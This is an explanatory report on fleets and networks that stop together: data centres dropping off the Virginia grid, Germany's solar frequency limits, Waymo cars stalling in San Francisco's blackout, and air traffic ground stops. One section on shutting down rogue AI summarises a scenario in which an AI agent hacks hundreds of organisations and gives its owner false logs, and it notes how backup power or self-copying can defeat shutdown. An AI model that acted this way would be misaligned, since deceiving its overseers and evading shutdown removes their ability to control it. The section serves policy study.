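The incident began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed. Reuters (2025) traced the failure to a 230 kV line near Fairfax that belongs to the utility Dominion Energy. It caused a short circuit, which lowered the voltage in the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnected the line.

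Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning or a falling branch, so automatic equipment reconnects the line after a moment in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The equipment tried three times at each end of the line, and only the first attempts at the two ends coincided. The timings come from NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025).

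| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the arrester fails) | 0 | 42 |
| 2 (both ends reconnect) | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 (one end reconnects) | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 (the other end reconnects) | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 (one end reconnects) | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 (the other end reconnects) | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The line's protection worked correctly each time.

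Computers can fail during dips like these, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to stored energy as soon as the voltage drops. Many of these supplies use batteries, either in a central unit serving 2 to 5 MW or in a small unit in each server rack. They normally switch back to the grid automatically once its voltage recovers. Other sites use a spinning flywheel, which drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over. Someone typically has to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

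Many of the data centres also counted voltage dips. Typically, three dips within one minute would move the site to backup power until a person reconnected it. This is a reasonable precaution for the owner, because repeated dips suggest that more will follow, and each one puts the computers and their cooling at risk. Manual reconnection lets someone check the supply first.

About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to the combination of the line's repeated reconnection attempts and the counting rule. Each was a standard precaution, and the line's equipment had no information about the counters. If each pair of attempts had come more than a minute after the previous pair, a counter set to three dips a minute would never have reached three, but the line would have stayed out of service longer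 after ordinary, temporary faults.

The counting rule resembled a software breaker but had no trial step to restore the connection automatically. This may have been fortunate, because more than a gigawatt of demand returning at once would have disturbed the grid again. NERC reported no significant problems with the reconnection but advised grid operators to agree with large users on how quickly they may return.

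### Why disconnecting disturbed the grid

With so much demand gone, power plants briefly produced more than users consumed. The grid's frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, as in Spain. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which produce reactive power. They also reduced power plants' output to avoid the risk of cascading outages, according to Reuters' *US data centre boom poses new risk to energy grid operators*.

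NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. It worried about a larger loss of demand, because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of big power plants but not of this much demand.

*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports a NERC engineer's count of about 60 separate data centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 MW. The largest accounted for less than 6% of the total, so no single site was large enough to cause the disturbance. If the sites' controls had reacted at different times, the grid would have absorbed the changes much as it absorbs factories starting and stopping. But the sites measured the same dips, and many had similar rules, so they left the grid together.

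Switching to backup power was the safe option for each owner, and the batteries and engines kept the servers powered. As Power Magazine pointed out, the resulting trouble on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. The owners could therefore keep using the rule for years without any sign that it was dangerous when many data centres followed it at once.

One condition for a useful pause in a market is that all the agents stop together. On a power grid, disconnecting is safest when users don't all do it at once. Disconnecting is itself an action on the grid, because it removes demand and power plants have to reduce their output to match.

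### A larger departure in July 2026

Data centres in Dominion's area dropped about 1,500 MW again on 17 February 2025. A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the company that operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, described it in preliminary findings the next month. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure put a 230 kV line out of service. The line's protection again worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power.

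Their departure raised the voltage, and the high voltage made a further 1,099 MW of data centres disconnect. PJM put the total drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its grid at the time. Operators reduced the output of power plants and brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The event caused large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant harm to reliability.

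In the second wave of the 2026 event, some data centres disconnected because others had. This is better evidence of interaction than anything in the 2024 event, when the data centres could have disconnected together simply because they all measured the same voltage dips. PJM described only one line fault in 2026, so a rule that disconnects a data centre after three dips probably does not explain the first wave either. Emanuel Bernabeu, a PJM manager, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early.

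The grid coped partly because it was large. PJM is connected to most of eastern North America, while the Texas grid is much smaller and has only weak links to its neighbours. The first wave in Virginia exceeded 2,600 MW, roughly the sudden loss of demand above which ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has estimated its system could be at risk of failure, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026).

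### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Germany discovered a similar danger in its solar panels before it caused a blackout. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above the normal 50 Hz. High frequency means there is too much power, so switching off a few small generators helps. Solar power was then a negligible part of the supply. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys reported that by 2012 Germany had about 31 GW of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network.

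On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could have switched off a large part of Germany's supply. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* compared the capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power plants. The European grid's reserve could cover a loss of only 3 GW.

The remedy was to give existing systems different switch-off frequencies. *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned*, a 2011 article, gives a range from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. If *P* is the total output of the solar systems and their limits are spread evenly between *f₁* and *f₂*, the output that has switched off by the time the frequency reaches *f* is

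*P × (f − f₁) / (f₂ − f₁)*

Suppose the systems produce 13 GW and the grid has a surplus of 2 GW. With a single limit at 50.2 Hz, all 13 GW switches off and the grid is suddenly 11 GW short. With limits spread over 1.3 Hz, 1 GW switches off for every 0.1 Hz rise in frequency. The surplus is gone by 50.4 Hz, so the other 11 GW stays on.

Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, according to pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out*. This has the same effect without abruptly switching off any one system.

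FNN, a German standards body for electricity networks, estimated in its *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) that changing the solar systems to stagger their disconnection would cost €65 million to €175 million. A German ordinance passed in July 2012 required network operators to carry out and pay for the work within three years. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that work on about 90,000 medium-sized installations fell behind schedule because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Changing the original rule before people had installed the equipment would have been much simpler.

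Staggering a stop also has drawbacks besides the expense. Owners whose systems have the lowest limits lose output first, and someone has to decide which owners get those limits. A staggered stop also takes longer, which is a serious drawback if the agents are doing harm and all need to stop at once.

Staggering the limits at which systems disconnect would not work equally well everywhere. In Germany, each solar system that switches off lowers the frequency, moving it away from the other systems' limits. In Spain, and in Virginia in 2026, disconnections raised the voltage towards the limits of those still connected. Staggering the limits in such cases slows the cascade and gives operators time to intervene, but the disconnections do not correct the problem that caused them. When a voltage dip ends within a tenth of a second, it is better for most users to stay connected or reconnect almost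 immediately.

### Ride-through rules for large users

Grid operators had already dealt with this problem at wind and solar plants, where inverters used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for these inverters in 2019. Large electricity users had no comparable national requirement, and NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres.

NERC set up a task force a month after the July 2024 event. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), listing seven measures for grid companies. These include testing data centres before they start operating, recording how they behave during faults, and working with their owners to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. Grid companies had to report what they were doing, but they did not have to adopt the measures. NERC was also preparing to register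 data centres and similar users of 20 MW or more, which would let it apply standards to them directly.

FERC, the federal energy regulator, decided that voluntary timetables were not enough. Its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the 3,800 MW event, directed NERC to file initial standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. According to PJM, the initial standards will not set minimum voltage or frequency limits for ride-through, but those should follow in 2027.

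Texas moved faster, with a new rule that took effect on 1 August 2026. ERCOT had recorded many cases since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped out during ordinary voltage disturbances. Under the rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), a site must stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds if the voltage falls below 35% of normal, 0.25 seconds between 35% and 50%, and 0.5 seconds between 50% and 80%. It must also tolerate voltages up to 20% above normal for one second. Every dip in Virginia in July 2024 was short enough that this rule would have required the data centres to stay connected.

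The rule still lets computers run on batteries during a deep voltage dip, but in most cases the site must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Sites that transfer their load to another supply have only half a second.

ERCOT also bars a site from moving to backup power just because it has counted a certain number of dips, if it was required to ride through each of them. Where the equipment makes such a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2024 fault produced six dips in 82 seconds.

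The rule has two large gaps. Sites operating by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make major changes, and so are many sites whose owners had signed connection agreements and arranged funding by then. Until 2028, a site may also leave the grid if the voltage stays more than 8% above normal for five seconds and its equipment needs protection. If one group of sites leaves, the voltage could therefore still rise enough to make another group leave.

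The Data Center Coalition, the data centre companies' trade association, objected to the pace in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). It asked for looser limits, a later cut-off date for exemptions, and more engineering work with ERCOT before the rule took effect. Other large users argued that ERCOT had no authority over its retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that the dispute could go to court.

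Enforcement is fairly lenient. A site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to find the cause, counted from ERCOT's request, another 90 to propose a remedy and normally another 180 to implement it. If a site poses an imminent risk to the grid, however, ERCOT can order it to disconnect until its owner shows that the site can comply.

### Whether cutting the power would stop an AI system

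The backup systems that disconnected the data centres from the grid also keep their computers running afterwards. This matters for plans to stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, argues that the American authorities could not do this quickly within the law. It cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The Virginia data centres also switched to on-site power in July 2024 and July 2026.

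The paper treats cutting grid power as the last of six responses, relevant only if the other five fail. Those five are detecting the problem, revoking the system's passwords and network access, shutting down the model, asking the data centre's operator to shut down the building, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm runs an AI agent for cyber operations on rented computers. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and gives its owner false logs, and the developer of the underlying model has no control over this copy of it.

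Colgan and colleagues see legal obstacles even when officials know where the computers are. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. The powers that might force network companies to cut a site off are unsuitable for the purpose, untested or both. Officials could also disagree about whether the system was out of control, especially if it was deceiving them. Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to AI systems that cannot quickly move to other computers. Cutting the power to one building achieves little if a system can copy itself elsewhere before anyone issues an order.

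American officials have some authority to take data centres off the grid, but its purpose is to relieve the grid, not to stop the computers. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that homes could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed a power distributor to direct large users to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Texas passed a law in June 2025 on cutting power to data centres in grid emergencies. Orders to use backup power can achieve their purpose without stopping any AI system, because the computers keep running on the generators.

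Cutting the grid supply would still have some effect, because backup power runs out. Batteries generally last just long enough for generators to start, and generators eventually run out of fuel. If a site had fuel for two days, officials could shut it down within two days by cutting grid power and blocking fuel deliveries. That could be useful against a system that does harm slowly, but it would be far too late against one that is already breaking into hospital computers.

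Some future sites will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6 GW gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas and another of about 2 GW that Microsoft is developing with the oil company Chevron. Officials could in principle shut off the gas supply instead, but that would raise other legal and practical questions.

AI companies are concentrating on software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are testing systems to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources the agents use. OpenAI wants the shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. These methods avoid the problem of backup power, but they only work if the company controls the computers, and in Colgan and colleagues' example it has lost that control.

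If officials cut grid power to several large data centres at once, they could cause a disturbance like the one in July 2024, while the computers kept running on backup power. Shutting down the servers in stages, with the operators' help, would stop the AI system and give power plants time to reduce their output.

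## Driverless cars that stopped in San Francisco's blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They are AI agents whose software interprets what cameras and other sensors detect, and steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. A car can request help from Waymo's remote-assistance team when a situation is unclear, but that evening too many cars requested help at once.

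### How the stoppage developed

The outage cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, and officials blamed a substation fire (Fortune, 2025). About 40,000 customers still had no power at 9:30 p.m., according to the local broadcaster KQED. The city advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer. The assistants give the car information or advice but don't drive it.

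The times below come from Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), AP's *Power restored to most in San Francisco after massive outage* (2025), and the city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| Shortly after 1:00 | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
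| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

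Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of the kind California's regulator counts, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

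The total overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals because it includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, and may count the same car more than once. It is also a poor guide to how bad the worst stops were, since Waymo declined to tell city politicians how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### How remote assistance linked the cars

Cars waiting for confirmation in different neighbourhoods all needed an answer from the same team, so each request could lengthen the wait for the others, even though the cars had no direct connection with one another.

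Suppose *n* assistants can each answer *s* requests a minute, and the fleet sends *r* requests a minute. If *r* is greater than *ns*, the number of waiting cars after *t* minutes is roughly

*Q = (r − ns) × t*

and a car that joins the queue then waits about *Q/(ns)* minutes. With ten assistants answering two requests a minute each, the team can handle 20. At 18 requests a minute, most cars would get an answer quickly. At 24, there would be 120 cars waiting after half an hour, and the next car would wait six minutes. A rise of a third in the number of requests is enough to turn a brief check into a traffic obstruction.

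These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car. A real queue would also grow more slowly after a while, since a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. But a stopped car blocks those behind it, and some of them may then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Somebody may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the support system treats every car as a separate case.

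The city's emergency staff also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests for remote assistance. The city had also had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and Waymo did not respond effectively until the mayor texted the company.

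Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timing supports him, since signals had been dark for about five hours before the queue became a serious problem, and Waymo then took almost another hour to suspend the service. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, called for regulations on remote operations, including a requirement for backup. The queue does not explain every problem, though, because the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before requests surged.

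### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, engineers want it to reach a minimal risk condition. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft of rules it adopted in April 2026, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The previous definition used the phrase "low-risk operating condition" and did not mention stopping.

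A car waiting for an answer at a junction is not strictly in this condition, because its driving system still works and it is meant to continue once it gets an answer. But it obstructs the traffic behind it in much the same way.

The definition concerns the risk of a crash. One stationary car with its hazard lights on usually poses little danger, because other drivers can see it and go round it. But a second car stopped beside it may block the street, and if cars have also stopped in the neighbouring streets, there may be no good detour. The cars may together shut off part of the road network even if each has reduced its own risk of a crash.

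A blackout also makes blocked streets more dangerous, because the fire department gets more calls about people stuck in lifts and building alarms. It received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507. Seven of the reports about stopped Waymo cars mentioned blocked public transport, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

City records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. SFMTA, writing also for the city's emergency services, thought its staff had reported only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work. It also acknowledged that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. The clearest evidence of harm is therefore the three cases the fire department documented: the two fires and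 the delayed ambulance.

Suspending the taxi service stopped new trips, but the cars were still on the streets, and reports peaked in the next two hours. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Like the braking car in the first section, these agents had to keep acting for some time before they could stop safely.

### When the stopping manoeuvre does the harm

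Moving out of the traffic lane can do more harm than staying stopped in it, although it seems the better option. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

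The following month, Cruise told federal regulators that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore tried to pull over. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor sideswipe, but there was a person under the car, so the safe action was to stay where it was. The company recalled its fleet to change the software.

The same Assembly paper describes a different kind of failure, in which the agent stopped acting while the car was still moving. In October 2021, a rounding error in a test car run by Pony.ai made the driving system switch itself off, and the car hit a street sign within two and a half seconds.

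The blackout and these other cases show that no single stopping rule is enough. The Waymo cars would have caused less obstruction if more of them had pulled over. The Cruise car injured someone further by pulling over, and the Pony.ai car needed a working controller to stop. A car needs reasonably accurate information about its surroundings to choose well between stopping at once and moving aside, but it may be stopping because it has lost that information.

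The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit to operate without drivers after allegations that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. General Motors now uses the technology for driver assistance in private cars.

### The case for waiting

Waymo can cite the 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed as evidence that they mostly coped. The cars made more than four such crossings for every long stop, even counting stops unrelated to traffic lights. The company also told Smart Cities Dive that most trips under way were completed. Human drivers were also causing congestion, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Tesla's taxis in the city had people at the wheel, so they can't be used to compare Waymo with another driverless fleet.

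There is also a good argument for asking before crossing. A car that wrongly enters a dark junction may kill someone, while a car that waits usually costs other people a little time. If *p* is the chance of a crash without confirmation, *H* the harm from such a crash, *w* the expected wait in minutes and *c* the harm done by each minute of waiting, and if confirmation removes the risk, then waiting is the better choice when

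*pH > cw*

When only one car makes a request, *w* is a matter of seconds. When many do, *w* grows with the queue, and *c* also grows because there are fewer ways round each stationary car. If an ambulance is behind the car, *c* may be very large. The same rule can therefore be right on a normal day and wrong in a citywide blackout, even if the junction looks identical. A car could detect the difference only if it had information on how many others were waiting and what was behind it.

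Waymo accepted part of this criticism. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it said it was now adapting them to its current fleet size. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a product manager told the hearing that the cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights in such an outage.

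This should shorten the queue considerably, but it removes a human check from some of the crossings where the software's confidence is lowest. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants told cars not to go, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always approved the crossing, the checks added delay and very little safety.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

Robotaxis stopped more abruptly in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. From 8:57 p.m., the police received reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said there were at least 100 of them, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police suspected a system failure but did not say which system had failed.

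The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. One man told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that he spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides, and that his calls to the number on the car's screen kept getting cut off. Police reported no injuries, although online videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

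A car stopped at a junction in San Francisco is mainly an obstacle, but a car stopped on a fast road also endangers its own passengers. The Wuhan cars therefore arguably never reached a minimal risk condition.

Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Some ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). A stationary driverless car still needs electricity for its computers and sensors, so its battery limits how long it can wait. Once the battery is empty, the car can no longer drive away and needs a tow truck.

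The number of cars that could stop together is also growing. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 over a separate problem with construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). By August it was operating in 15 American cities (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026).

### Rules that followed

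After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported in late April. This limits the size of a future stoppage but doesn't address its causes, so the authorities also called for a review.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after almost two years of work that began well before the blackout. Since 1 July, a company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know what the car is doing. Officials can also declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars out within two minutes of the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At the 5:32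 fire in December, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first asked companies to keep away. But a car boxed in by traffic can't leave even if it is ordered to.

The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. When Cruise cars kept blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

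Companies must also report "immobilizations", and state whether several of their cars were affected at once and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. But the term covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for advice, and then drives on, does not count. Under that definition, more than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would have gone unreported to the DMV. Another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, and the city can't see where the stops happened or how long they lasted.

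The California State Assembly paper lists new training and licensing requirements for remote assistants but no minimum number of assistants per car. San Francisco had asked for a broader requirement that companies write emergency plans that grow with fleet size and test them in exercises with the city. In August 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan after the company added detail on protecting riders when service breaks down. The city made its request in a proceeding whose first proposed decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions, permits and airports but not disaster planning.

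## Air traffic control as a network that can be paused

Air traffic is the strongest evidence that physical networks can be paused. Airliners cannot stop in mid-air, yet controllers regularly suspend traffic to an airport or a region, and in 2001 they cleared United States airspace within hours. During a pause, most aircraft wait safely at airports, whereas the driverless cars in San Francisco stopped in the road and blocked other traffic.

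People made nearly all the decisions in the two cases below. The main automated part was a British program that used fixed rules, not AI, to prepare flight plans for controllers. The same method of stopping could still apply to AI agents, because holding an aircraft at its gate works the same way whether a person or an AI flies it.

### How a ground stop works

A ground stop is an order that keeps certain aircraft on the ground, such as all those bound for one airport or one block of airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration runs American air traffic control, and its *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* gives a ground stop priority over every other way of managing traffic. Controllers must consider milder measures before ordering a ground stop. Only the office that ordered the stop can release an aircraft from it. A local control centre can stop traffic within its own area if it expects the problem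 to last no more than 30 minutes, but it needs the national command centre's approval to extend the stop.

Aircraft already in the air continue to their destination, circle until they can land, or divert to another airport. They can do this because they carry extra fuel. An American airliner on a domestic flight must carry enough to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate airport if the weather requires one, and then fly for another 45 minutes.

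If *N* is the number of aircraft in the air, *a* the number taking off each minute and *b* the number landing, then

*dN/dt = a − b*

A ground stop halts takeoffs while landings continue, so the number of aircraft in the air falls to zero. Unlike a suspended market, air traffic keeps changing during a pause, but it becomes safer as long as controllers keep working and runways stay open.

A ground stop takes time to have its full effect. Suppose an airport normally receives 40 flights an hour, each lasting two hours, and a storm halves the number it can land. When the stop begins, 80 aircraft are already on their way. The airport can land 40 of them over the next two hours, and the other 40 have to circle or divert. Without the stop, the surplus would keep growing by 20 aircraft an hour after that.

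### The American grounding of 11 September 2001

By 9:03 a.m. on 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. Controllers at the New York centre stopped departures in their area at 9:06, according to the aviation news service AIN (2007), and two minutes later ordered aircraft already flying there to leave. The FAA extended the ground stop nationwide at 9:26.

At 9:42 the FAA's command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* calls this order unprecedented and reports that about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident. Other counts range from 4,300 to 4,873, partly because only some included small private aircraft.

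Stopping departures before ordering aircraft to land made the landings easier. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) gives 40,000 flights for a typical weekday, an average of 28 departures a minute. In the 16 minutes between the two national orders, the departure stop therefore probably kept more than 400 aircraft out of the air.

According to *We Guide You Home*, by the controllers' union NATCA, 2,800 aircraft landed in the first hour and more than 4,500 within three hours. The first figure is about 47 landings a minute, less than twice the round-the-clock average, so the country as a whole had enough runways. Accounts differ on when the last aircraft landed. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an article for the US National Archives, reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m., while AIN reported airliners landing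 until 2:07 p.m.

Airlines generally let flights continue to the first suitable airport, which was usually their destination. Southwest Airlines had only three aircraft land elsewhere, although Continental ordered 100 diversions. Gates at major airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals had to park on taxiways, where they blocked ground traffic. If the wave of arrivals had lasted longer, airports might have run out of places to park them.

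Flights over the oceans had fewer options. Some turned back, but about 120 diverted to Canada, which landed them before closing its own airspace. Two Korean Air jets reached Whitehorse, in the Yukon, low on fuel. The American pause was safe partly because a neighbouring country had room to land the diverted flights, much as Spain's grid later restarted with power from France and Morocco.

A ground stop also depends on pilots obeying it, because controllers, unlike a futures exchange, can only give instructions, which an agent can ignore. The hijackers of United Airlines Flight 93 did not obey, and the plane crashed at 10:03. Officials acknowledged they would struggle to stop small planes from leaving airfields without control towers, and the next day two fighter jets escorted a Cessna to the ground.

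The government had a 1971 plan for grounding civil aircraft in a defence emergency, but AIN thought the officials in charge were probably unaware of it. They improvised, using tasks controllers already did every day, such as holding departures and sending aircraft to other airports.

The restart took much longer than the stop. On 12 September, diverted flights could continue to their original destinations, and airlines could fly empty aircraft and crews to where they were needed. Passenger flights resumed at 11 a.m. the next day, but only at airports that had met new security requirements. Their number grew from 52 to at least 200 within three hours, according to a chronology by AIN (2007). By 4:30 p.m., 250 commercial aircraft were in the air.

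A week after the attacks, about 60% of commercial flights had resumed. Security checks and passengers' fear of flying slowed the recovery, so its pace is a poor estimate of how fast a network can restart after a technical fault.

### The British failure of 28 August 2023

Britain's main air traffic control company, NATS, restricted flights on 28 August 2023 after its system for processing flight plans stopped. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

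A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, converts each plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. A program at NATS then extracts the British part of the route for controllers. On this occasion it went through the following steps:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, called APSOV.
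2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET, then ETRAT. It rejected both because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. It tried the next waypoint, DVL, which stood for Deauville in northern France.
4. It found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same abbreviation.

The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers false information. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, leaving both disconnected within about 20 seconds.

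More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, but the failure also required an unusual combination of route and missing waypoints. The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering that combination.

### Why the backup failed too

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which protected it against a fire or a broken machine. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it had the same fault.

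Suppose each machine has a chance *p* of breaking down in a given month, independently of the other, and there is a chance *q* that an input arrives which the shared software can't handle. If both chances are small, the chance of losing both machines is roughly

*p² + q*

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 10,000, the chance that both machines break down independently is one in a million. The chance of losing both is still slightly above one in 10,000, because adding a second machine does not reduce *q*.

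Writing different software for the backup would reduce the risk, although two programs can still share a mistake in their specification. NATS uses different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. It argued that developing and checking a second flight-plan program would cost too much, and neither NATS nor the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any other air traffic control provider that had one.

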